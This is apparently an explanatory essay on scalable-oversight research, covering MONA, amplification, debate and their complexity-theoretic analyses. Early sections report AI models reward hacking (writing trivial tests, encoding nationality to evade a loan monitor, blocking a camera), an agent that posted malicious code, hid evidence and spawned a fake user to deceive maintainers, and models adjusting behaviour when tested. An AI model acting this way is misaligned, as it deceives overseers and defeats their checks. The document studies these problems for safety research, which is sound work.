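In the programming environment, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was clearly cheating after about 500 training steps. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, because the models would otherwise have been too good at the task to improve.

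In the loan environment, the "correct" decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh, and then to reject applications with harsh descriptions. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score stayed about the same.

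For the third environment, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures from the data that the DeepMind team released:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a program that knew how to do the task, but a real overseer of a hard task wouldn't know how to do it. Heath replaced the program with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behavior. The agent no longer cheated, but it also rarely did the task. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that can't do the task has little opportunity to cheat. The last row is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is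 safe.

These environments were also built so that cheating was possible and earned more reward. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in auctions. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, they tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves out

MONA gets less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning almost by definition. In 2016, AlphaGo baffled expert players with a move that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose mistakes they think do limited harm.

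MONA can still do better than imitation. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well an expert would do if the expert took over afterwards. The researchers proved that an agent that perfectly maximizes this rating does at least as well as the expert. At every step it can choose what the expert would have done, and it chooses something else only if the expected result is better.

The protection works only if the overseer judges a plan by how good it looks in advance, rather than by how it turns out. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed model make the loan decision and used the result to rate the rewritten application. The agent cheated again, by learning to write in a tone that swayed the fixed model.

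The researchers also warn about overseers who rely on a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never tell the overseer why. Amplification creates a similar risk. If H asks copies of M how well an action will work, they may recommend an action that succeeds for reasons H would reject. H would need to ask for the reasons as well as the prediction.

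MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. A model can still flatter the overseer, or write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. Hubinger's worry about approval concerns this kind of hack, since one persuasive answer can be enough to fool H. The experiments are good evidence that rating each action separately is safer than rewarding a whole sequence, as recursive reward modeling may do, but they don't show that approval is as safe as imitation.

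### Gamed graders in current systems

Approval gaming already happens in ordinary training, as in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment. Christiano made this a theme of the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described training on human ratings as a temporary fix, because it rewards an AI for scoring highly rather than for helping people. Field also reports that AI systems are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

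Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in the year. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It was trying to win the maintainers' approval by deceiving them. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behavior. An agent trained only on task completion might have learned to do the same.

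Gaming also makes it harder to tell whether a model has met its training target. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognize when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. An overseer who inspects M, as both Christiano and Hubinger propose, would have to detect gaming by a model that knows it is being inspected.

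Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is in today's models. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. A year later, Christiano was more alarmed, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

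## What must each variant be able to divide into subtasks?

Imitation requires H to divide the work of finding a good answer, while approval and recursive reward modeling only require H to divide the work of judging one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls the first factored generation and the second factored evaluation, and treats both as forms of factored cognition. For example, a participant in factored generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in factored evaluation would decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question.

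Factored evaluation is the hypothesis that workers who each see a small part of the problem can together judge how good a proposed answer is. This is weaker than the full factored cognition hypothesis. A team that can find the right answer can often judge a proposal by comparing the two, but a team may also recognize a good answer that it couldn't have found. The comparison works best when there is only one right answer, since writing one good essay doesn't by itself enable a team to tell whether a different essay is good.

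### The factors of 8,051

Suppose the question is which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,051. The smaller one can't exceed the square root of 8,051, which is about 89.7. Under imitation, H can ask whether there is a factor between 2 and 30, between 31 and 60, or between 61 and 89. The workers below split each range again until a question covers a single number, such as "Does 83 divide 8,051?" One worker gets exactly 97, the result goes back up the tree, and M trains on the answer "83 and 97". The search can take up to 88 divisions, or 24 if the workers try only prime numbers.

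Under approval, M proposes 83 and 97, and H needs one multiplication to check them. H can divide that multiplication too, by asking one copy of M for 80 × 97 (7,760) and another for 3 × 97 (291), then adding the replies. The team only has to check the factors, but M still has to find them. If M guesses a number from 2 to 89 at random, it will be right once in 88 attempts on average, which is often enough to learn from. With a number hundreds of digits long, M would almost never guess right, and it would learn nothing from H's approval until it did.

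Recursive reward modeling relies on the same multiplication, but the reward model has to extend H's judgments to pairs of numbers H never checked. If it has learned to check only the product's last digit and rough size, it will accept the correct answer for 87 × 93, which is 8,091, but also wrong answers such as 8,071.

In a debate, Alice might answer that 8,051 is 83 × 97 while Bob maintains that it is prime. Bob has to dispute some step of Alice's multiplication. If he disputes that 3 × 97 is 291, H can work out that one product and declare Alice the winner.

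Ought uses a similar example, a Sudoku puzzle, to explain part of why it switched from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019. It also saw no point in using a tree of workers to reproduce what an expert or a trained model can already do, as long as somebody can check the result.

### When judging is no easier

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose M correctly says that 8,053 is prime. The answer gives H no factors to multiply, so the simplest way to check it is to try dividing 8,053 by all 24 primes up to 89.

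They argue that the advantage returns if H also asks for an explanation. It does for 8,051, because M can explain that the number isn't prime by giving its factors. But 8,053 is prime, and the obvious explanation is a list of 24 failed divisions, which takes as long to check as to write.

Long-range policy forecasts are harder still. Suppose H asks which of two transit systems would serve a city better over the next thirty years, and M answers "the first". Christiano and colleagues show how H might divide the question of which design is better:

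- **Usefulness.** Which groups of passengers would each design serve badly? How many people use transit now, and how will that change? How often would the system break down?
- **Cost.** What did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ? How much disruption would construction cause? How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- **Risks.** What could go wrong with each design?

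Factored evaluation saves very little work here, because an H who rates M's answer needs nearly all of this tree, and an imitating H needs the whole tree to produce an answer. Asking M for its reasons helps a little. H can then check M's current passenger numbers, but not whether the trend will last for thirty years or whether M has left out something important.

An imperfect division can still help M improve, but it also affects what M learns to value. If H never asks about noise, M won't learn that a transit system should be quiet.

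Some tasks may not divide well in either way. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by expertise instead of dividing the task. Each expert only rules out answers in their own field. For example, a heart specialist can tell that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but can't say what it is. However, ruling out one answer gives M much less information than naming the right one.

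### 364 questions or six

If every question leads to three subquestions and the tree has five levels below the top question, it contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 questions. At 15 minutes each, the whole tree takes 91 hours of work. A single path from top to bottom contains six questions and takes an hour and a half.

During training, M answers the subquestions, so H never has to work through the whole tree. But before a capable M exists, researchers who want to know whether people can divide a task have to use people in M's place. This is why Saunders thought approval-based schemes were easier to test with people, mentioning the size of the trees and the access to human experts who know everything in the tree. An expert who has read a whole book can answer a question about chapter 12 at once, whereas a production experiment might need dozens of workers who have each read a page.

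Ought describes reaching factored evaluation by this route. Its production trees became extremely large for any interesting task, so it considered a scheme already close to factored evaluation, in which experts would stand in for whole branches and Ought would expand only the branches an adversary chose. The adversary would win by finding a place where the division fails.

The saving comes from checking only one path, which judging an answer doesn't guarantee. Ought's evaluation trees also grew too large, and one ran for more than two months without finishing. Ought then introduced Most Interesting Branch, in which an honest expert and a malicious one agree on one path to explore and each accepts the other's answers in the rest of the tree. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) makes a similar point about asking a model to criticize a criticism, which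 examines one issue more deeply and doesn't require solving every subproblem.

Checking one path puts a lot of weight on whoever picks it. Suppose exactly one of the 243 claims at the bottom is false:

- If the author of the answer picks the path, H will never see the false claim.
- If the path is random, H has a 1 in 243 chance of reaching it.
- If an opponent knows where the flaw is and gains by exposing it, H will reach it every time.

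The six-question figure therefore assumes a picker who understands the whole tree and wants to find the error. Even when the answer is right, a hostile picker can lead H to the true claim H is most likely to reject, so H has to judge well even on the hardest path.

### Which questions must M practice?

M's training has to include the subquestions, so an M that can factor whole numbers also needs training on questions such as whether 8,051 has a factor between 61 and 89.

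In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that M would get enough practice on the easy ones, which all the harder ones depend on. On the permutation task, M had to apply a rule between 2 and 63 times. If they had picked the number of applications evenly from that range, only 3% of the questions would have asked for two or three applications, and more than half would have asked for 32 or more. They instead gave equal shares to five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63). The mix also determines how M divides its limited capacity among the questions. For realistic tasks, they expect developers to start with the questions of interest and then work out which others to add.

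Approval changes which questions M must be trained to answer. Judging the proposal 83 × 97 requires training on multiplication rather than on searching a range. The questions also change as M improves, because H has to judge M's current proposals.

### Leaving something out

If H's evaluation omits some aspect of the task, M may optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction, as Leike and colleagues warn. For example, if H checks only that M's two numbers multiply to 8,051, then 1 × 8,051 will pass. M may well give this answer, because it works for every number and requires no search.

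An omission usually does less harm under imitation. If H forgets to consider noise when writing a transit plan, the plan may turn out noisy, but training doesn't push M toward noisier plans than H would write. Under approval, training will push M toward noisier plans whenever they score better on cost or speed.

In another of Leike and colleagues' examples, M writes a research paper and an assistant reviews it. The assistant checks that M ran the experiments correctly and that the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results. A paper could pass all of these checks and still describe a dangerous procedure, because none of them covers safety. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for aspects the division omits. They also suggest judging the division by later real-world outcomes, though for a thirty-year forecast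 those outcomes would come too late.

People may also fail to notice that something is missing within a single step. In an experiment with arguments about film reviews, judges often did not notice that key evidence was missing (Ought, 2020).

### Do errors accumulate?

In a production tree, one wrong reply near the bottom can spoil the answer at the top. Suppose each of 364 workers is right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and every reply matters. The chance that the tree contains no error is 0.99³⁶⁴, or 2.6%. Ought's remedy is to give the same subtask to several people and let them vote. With three people on each subtask and a majority vote, the chance rises to 90%.

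Evaluation trees can fail differently, by rejecting good answers. In its film review experiment, Ought showed each judge one step of an argument and accepted the claim only if every step looked valid. Suppose an argument has five steps and the verdict on each is right 90% of the time. This rule accepts an argument with one bad step only if the verdict on that step is wrong and the other four are right, which happens 7% of the time. But it also accepts a sound argument only 59% of the time, because all five verdicts must be right, and it rejects sound arguments more often as they get longer.

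These figures assume that errors occur at random. Voting doesn't help if everybody falls for the same argument, and approval training rewards M for finding such arguments.

Errors may also build up from one round of training to the next. Leike and colleagues explain that if the first model is aligned, and each aligned model can help train an aligned successor without letting errors grow, then every later model is aligned too. This argument has the form of a proof by mathematical induction, and it fails if any round introduces more error than the next can correct.

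*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies a related chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. It treats each step as a game between unequal players and uses Elo scores, the rating system from chess, to estimate the chance that the overseer wins. Adding steps narrows the gap between each overseer and the model it oversees, but also creates more chances to fail.

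The table shows this with made-up numbers. The final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and the rules of the game are worth 400 points to whoever is overseeing.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of steps for their own games in a similar way. Their model suggests that adding rounds can't make up for an unreliable overseer, though it doesn't describe dividing a task into subtasks.

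### Learning to divide better

Pierre de Fermat's 17th-century method is a better way to factor 8,051 than searching three ranges. It starts with the nearest square above 8,051, which is 90² = 8,100. The difference is 49, or 7², so 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97. An H who knows this method needs a couple of subquestions instead of dozens.

If H doesn't know a faster method, a model trained to imitate H's subquestions will keep dividing the problem into ranges to search. M might learn a faster method internally, since it trains only on final answers. But those answers still come from H's slow search, so M gets no training on numbers too large for that search to handle. To get past this limit, the system has to learn to divide problems better than its first human teachers did.

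Saunders doubted that imitation could take this step without a search for approval. With approval, M can propose subquestions and H can rate how useful they are. M might then propose "What is the nearest square above 8,051?" even if H would never have thought to ask it.

A partial answer for imitation is that H could eventually delegate the choice of subquestions to a sophisticated M, as Christiano and colleagues expect. An M that imitates a large team would then choose subquestions as well as that team could after long thought, and a team of people could rediscover Fermat's method, since Fermat himself found it. But the team would probably have to try many methods and keep the best, and this kind of search again makes imitation behave like approval. Saunders's doubt seems right for problems where nobody can reason directly to a good division into subtasks.

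With approval, H can also leave the dividing to M. In one strategy that Ought tried, each expert gives a complete argument broken into steps, and judges check the steps. In another, from Christiano and Saunders, the judge asks the experts which procedure to use to choose between their answers. Neither strategy was sufficient by itself. A malicious expert can recommend a procedure that favors the wrong answer, so H still has to tell a good procedure from a bad one.

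### How much should each worker see?

What people can divide also depends on how much of the problem each of them may look at. Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), distinguishes two kinds of overseer:

- A **high-bandwidth overseer** has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the question and the replies as that time allows.
- A **low-bandwidth overseer** can read only messages from a fixed, finite set. Anything longer has to pass from worker to worker unread.

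The narrow view is meant to keep out corrupting arguments and threats, which Christiano calls attacks in *Universality and security amplification*. He wants to break questions down until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. Adding more people doesn't help, because an argument that corrupts one person will also corrupt ten copies of that person.

This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano imagines picking questions at random by some sensible method and defines

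k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q. Half the time, the method picks a question and then takes one of its subquestions. A subquestion that comes up in many different inquiries is therefore likelier, and so simpler, than the questions that lead to it. "When did this happen?" could come from an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or one into the effects of the Spanish flu. With 16 subquestions per question, the subquestion is sure to be simpler if more than 32 equally likely questions lead to it. Christiano expected somebody to find a better definition, but this one explains why dividing a question might remove the details an attack needs.

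He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ (100 million) random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. Saunders calculates that a set of 10⁸ possible messages allows about ten words of ordinary English, and a set of 10³⁰ allows about 38. At the lower limit, a worker could read a short question such as "Does 83 divide 8,051?" but not a full paragraph.

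Multiplication is still possible when each worker sees so little, because workers can handle a few digits at a time by fixed rules. The hand-written overseer in the 2018 experiments also never received a whole problem. Judging whether a novel's prose flows is much harder if no worker may read more than ten words. Translation suffers too, and Christiano accepts that the system may not learn French and may recommend a dictionary instead. He hopes it could compensate by learning to safely use outside sources, including human experts.

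Saunders points out that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, because the set of possible messages is finite. If a task is impossible for any number of lookup tables working together, it is also impossible for a team of these overseers. He therefore thinks people would first have to write down explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that rather than from people directly.

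It is unclear how much ability would be lost. Christiano played a game in which two debaters argue about the contents of an image that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends that claim by describing lines and angles, until the dispute narrows to a single pixel that the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed an honest player could win quite easily. But a commenter on Saunders's post replied that this works only if people can explain the difference they see. Most of us can tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to say how.

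The division itself must also be safe. Saunders gives the example of dividing "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Both subquestions look harmless, but together they produce an action optimized for a rough guess at the user's values. Showing each worker less information makes this kind of mistake harder to notice.

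Another commenter suggested using a high-bandwidth team once to write the rules for a low-bandwidth one. An attack on the first team could end up in the rules, but the team might be small enough to make this unlikely. For example, a tree of 10¹⁵ people might be safe where one of 10²⁰ would not be.

The trade-off in how much of an answer H sees at once is probably worse for approval than for imitation. Approval trains M to write whatever H rates highly, so showing H more of the answer gives M more room to manipulate H. But H can't judge qualities such as the flow of a novel or the balance of a policy forecast from ten words at a time.

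## How hard a problem could each variant solve in theory?

Theorists have also compared the variants without asking what real people can divide, by replacing H with an algorithm. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced this approach in their 2018 paper on debate, and Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended it to amplification. He makes three assumptions:

- H can carry out any procedure whose number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question, such as n³ steps for a question of n symbols.
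- H can consult M at any point, and M replies at once.
- M meets its training target perfectly, however much computing this takes.

A variant reaches a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which any perfectly trained M gives the right answer. H doesn't need to be able to check that answer. The classes below consist of yes-or-no questions, and each includes the ones above it.

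| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Problems that a program can solve in a polynomial number of steps |
| NP | Problems where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in a polynomial number of steps |
| PSPACE | Problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXP | Problems that a program can solve in an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ |
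| NEXP | Problems where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in an exponential number of steps |
| R | Problems that some program always solves eventually, with no limit on time or memory |

Deciding whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 89 is an NP problem, because the factor 83 proves that the answer is yes. The gaps between classes can be very large. If n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

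Hubinger's results, including an improvement he made soon afterwards, are as follows:

| Method | Class it reaches |
|---|---|
| Imitating H alone | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification (weak HCH) | EXP |
| Approval-based amplification | EXP |
| Recursive reward modeling | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification (strong HCH) | R |

In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of the opponent that doesn't know what the opponent has said elsewhere in the debate. A liar must then settle every detail of the story in advance or risk a contradiction.

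Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so the table isn't a ranking. He had first placed all three amplification variants in PSPACE, but a commenter sketched a proof that weak HCH could go beyond that class.

### One step at a time

The PSPACE proof is simpler than the EXP proof and shows why amplification can solve such hard problems. It uses a Turing machine, a minimal model of a computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and an internal state. Fixed rules determine what the machine writes, where the head moves and which state comes next.

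Suppose a machine has to decide whether a row of 1s has an even length. It starts in the state Even. Whenever it reads a 1, it switches between Even and Odd and moves right. At the first blank cell it stops, and the answer is "yes" if the state is Even. On the tape "11" this takes three steps.

H's strategy, slightly simplified, has two rules. When given the original problem, H writes down the machine's starting position and asks M how the machine will finish from there. When given a position, H works out one step. If the machine stops, H reports the result. Otherwise, H asks M about the new position and repeats M's answer.

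| Question | What H works out | H's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does "11" have an even number of 1s? | The machine starts in state Even at cell 1 | Whatever M says about that position |
| How does it finish from Even, cell 1? | It reads 1 and moves to Odd, cell 2 | Whatever M says about that position |
| How does it finish from Odd, cell 2? | It reads 1 and moves to Even, cell 3 | Whatever M says about that position |
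| How does it finish from Even, cell 3? | It reads a blank and stops | Yes |

A perfect imitator gives H's answer to every question. It must answer "yes" to the last question, which H can answer alone. It must then answer "yes" to the question before it, because H would repeat that reply, and so on back to the original problem. The same argument works for any machine that eventually stops.

H has to copy out the whole tape each time, so the tape can be only polynomially long, which gives PSPACE. The number of steps can be far larger. A machine with ten states and a tape of 100 binary cells has about 10³³ possible configurations, but H never works out more than one step at a time.

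To reach EXP, H asks what one tape cell contains at one moment, such as cell 5,000 after a million steps. The answer depends on the answers to a few similar questions about the previous step. H can ask about a tape far too long to read, because even a number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. Strong HCH reaches R because H can pass a pointer to the tape instead of copying it, but this assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has.

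The people in these proofs follow a fixed rule and need not know what the machine is computing. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of tree, so the proofs' strong results rely on the trees whose safety is hardest to defend.

Debate reaches PSPACE more naturally. Many PSPACE problems amount to deciding whether the first player can win a game, which means having a move such that, whatever the second player does, the first has another good move, and so on to the end. The debaters play the game and H checks who won. A commenter on Hubinger's post found this proof more convincing than the ones about Turing machines, because debate is also supposed to work by narrowing down a disagreement.

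H may not have to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) considered a calculation made up of many simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For about a million operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits, with 20 to locate the operation Bob chose and 3 to check it. They proved that a similar method works for everything debate can efficiently decide, but they assumed all-powerful debaters.

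### Why the proofs don't separate the variants

All three EXP results rest on the imitation proof. In the proof for approval-based amplification, H scores M's proposal by its distance from H's own answer. Training M for approval then leads to HCH, as imitation does, so the imitation proof still applies. For recursive reward modeling, Hubinger also assumes that a reward model predicts these scores perfectly and that M takes only one action per attempt.

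These proofs show that approval and learned rewards can do at least as much as imitation in theory. They can't show whether approval does more, because H never judges an answer on its merits.

The variants do differ if training stops after a fixed number of rounds. After one round, an imitator of H can solve only problems in P. Under approval, H can ask M for a factor of a large number and score the answer 1 if it divides the number, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if M replies that there is no factor. A perfect M will then find a factor whenever one exists, and the same scheme works for every problem in NP.

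Adding a few more rounds doesn't take imitation beyond P, since a tree of fixed depth contains only polynomially many people, each taking polynomially many steps. Approval, as far as anyone knows, can solve harder problems with each added round. Hubinger's table doesn't show this advantage because he lets the loop run to its limit. The advantage depends on perfect training, since a real M would almost never guess a factor of a very large number.

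### Perfect models and tireless people

Another commenter used the results to object that the existing safety arguments don't establish that anything we could build would be safe. Those arguments describe perfectly trained models, which would solve problems outside P. According to the commenter, we can't build machines that do this, at least not at any useful size.

Hubinger agreed with the main point of the objection. He didn't think it was necessarily a problem for the methods, but said that researchers would need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. The objection seems right to me as a criticism of the safety arguments, because a computer taking 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40 million years to go through the 10³³ positions of the 100-cell machine.

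The proofs may still be useful. A commenter compared them to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm would find the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has either, but he would rather adapt an algorithm that has such a proof than one that doesn't.

People also aren't polynomial-time algorithms. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but no person could do it, and people can solve small cases of problems that probably aren't in P. A complexity class describes how the work grows as questions get longer, whereas a person has a limited amount of time and patience. Hubinger regards the proofs as something like analogies for comparing how powerful the proposals are.

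Real people also make mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models a person as giving answers that vary and may be consistently wrong on some questions. Repeating a question can average out random errors, but avoiding a consistent error requires asking a different question. For example, if H always misjudges whether a policy is fair, the system might have to ask who gains and who loses instead.

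### Why the results must relativize

In 2025, Irving also argued that results of this kind are relevant to AI safety only if they relativize. A result relativizes if it still holds when everyone involved can consult a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Human judgment is like such a black box, since we can ask people questions but can't write out their judgment as a program.

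This requirement explains why debate needs two debaters. According to a theorem in complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. That would make the second debater unnecessary, but the proof depends on rewriting the checker's procedure as algebra, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas are correct when 0 means false and 1 means true, but the checker catches lies by also trying other values, such as x = 5.

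The single-prover proof no longer works when the procedure includes human judgment as a black box, because the proof needs answers for values other than true and false. A person can decide whether an estimate of Denmark's pineapples includes tinned ones, but has no answer for the case where "tinned" equals 5. Two competing debaters can still reach PSPACE, because the judge only has to ask the box ordinary questions. Hubinger's PSPACE proof for amplification also still works, since one of the machine's steps can be a question that H answers by judgment.

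Irving describes this as a rule of thumb, and passing it isn't enough. It accounts for how little we can see inside human judgment, but not for the AI's limits.

### Obfuscated arguments

Those limits make obfuscated arguments possible in debate. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

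Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long that nobody has publicly factored. A fast test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater could still claim that it is, and argue as follows:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without getting closer to factoring the number. Each claim divides into claims about smaller ranges, and almost all of those are true. A judge who checks a few will find nothing wrong.

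The honest debater can answer with a proof that the fast test works. But the dishonest one can make the same complaint about that proof, insisting that some step must be wrong even though it doesn't know which. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step checked so far looks fine.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that finding factors is hard and that checking the proof is easier. They were more worried about physics questions. They could build obfuscated arguments for every one they had been studying, using roughly this method:

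1. Choose a claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure the claim would support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue for the claim, and repeat the process with further claims.

This eventually gives the debater either a true claim to defend or many substantial false claims to build on.

They believed the problem might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate. To rate a long argument from M, H has to ask copies of M about its steps, and if M can't find the flaw, the copies probably can't either. Approval training seems more vulnerable to this problem than imitation, because it searches for arguments whose errors H and the copies miss.

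The problem also weakens the case for the table of classes. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP in which the checker may also use random choices. This means the debaters would need enough computing power to check the whole argument, whereas the original hope was that they could navigate an argument far too large for them to check.

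### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
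4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong. In every round but the last, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply. The last round uses human judgment instead.

Suppose Alice claims that a hard-to-factor number is prime and keeps dividing the possible factors into three equal ranges. Bob knows from the fast primality test that the number has a factor, so he gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 2/3 in the first round and 8/9 in the second. If a person could check a range after five rounds, Bob's estimate would by then be 242/243.

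If Alice says this is too low, she is right in 242 of 243 debates and gains 1/243 each time. She loses 242/243 in the remaining debate, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is.

An honest Alice knows which subclaims are true, so she can catch Bob if he doubts them without good reason. The available rewards grow each round, so catching him late makes up for earlier losses.

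This works only if Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in an honest argument and her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose the claim is that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the claim means overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, so ρ is 4. If a proof needs all of its 99 steps to be right, ρ is 99. Bob could then reject the whole proof while doubting each step by only about 1%, and Alice would gain very little by correcting him.

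Bob must also be able to use more computation than Alice. The bound on how much he needs contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee applies only to the average over many questions, so the result on any one question may still be wrong.

The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest Bob can still win on average against an unstable false argument. However, it also rejects true arguments that have no stable form. It doesn't distinguish an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it solves only part of the problem Barnes and Christiano described. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that machine-checked proofs could cover mathematics, and debate could handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

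The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and became co-authors on the corrected version in July 2026. They then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states an answer to each subclaim. Bob can then either show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further.

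If Alice is lying about the drug studies, at least a quarter of those she calls favorable are false or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim. Over five levels, that chance falls to about one in a thousand, and he may need thousands of debates to be confident of catching her. With 99 studies at every level, checking the whole tree would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims. This protocol works on each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

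Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. The number of human judgments it needs must grow like ρ to the power of the number of levels. For a five-level argument in which each claim depends on all three of its subclaims, that is 3⁵, or 243, which is also the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so debate saves almost nothing over checking every one of them. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit what Bob knows about the subject or relax the black-box assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like computer code.

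## What have experiments on divided cognitive work found?

The proofs replace H with an algorithm that never gets tired or confused. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tested factored cognition and factored evaluation with teams of real people. Ought didn't train a model on the teams' answers, so these experiments test amplification without distillation. In later experiments, language models did most of the work.

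### Subquestions and ten-minute turns

Ought's first experiments had people produce answers through divided work. Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In six of the sessions, participants worked together on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, by dividing them into subquestions. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, including time spent discussing strategy. Ought called the sessions exploratory, meaning that they helped improve the method but didn't provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

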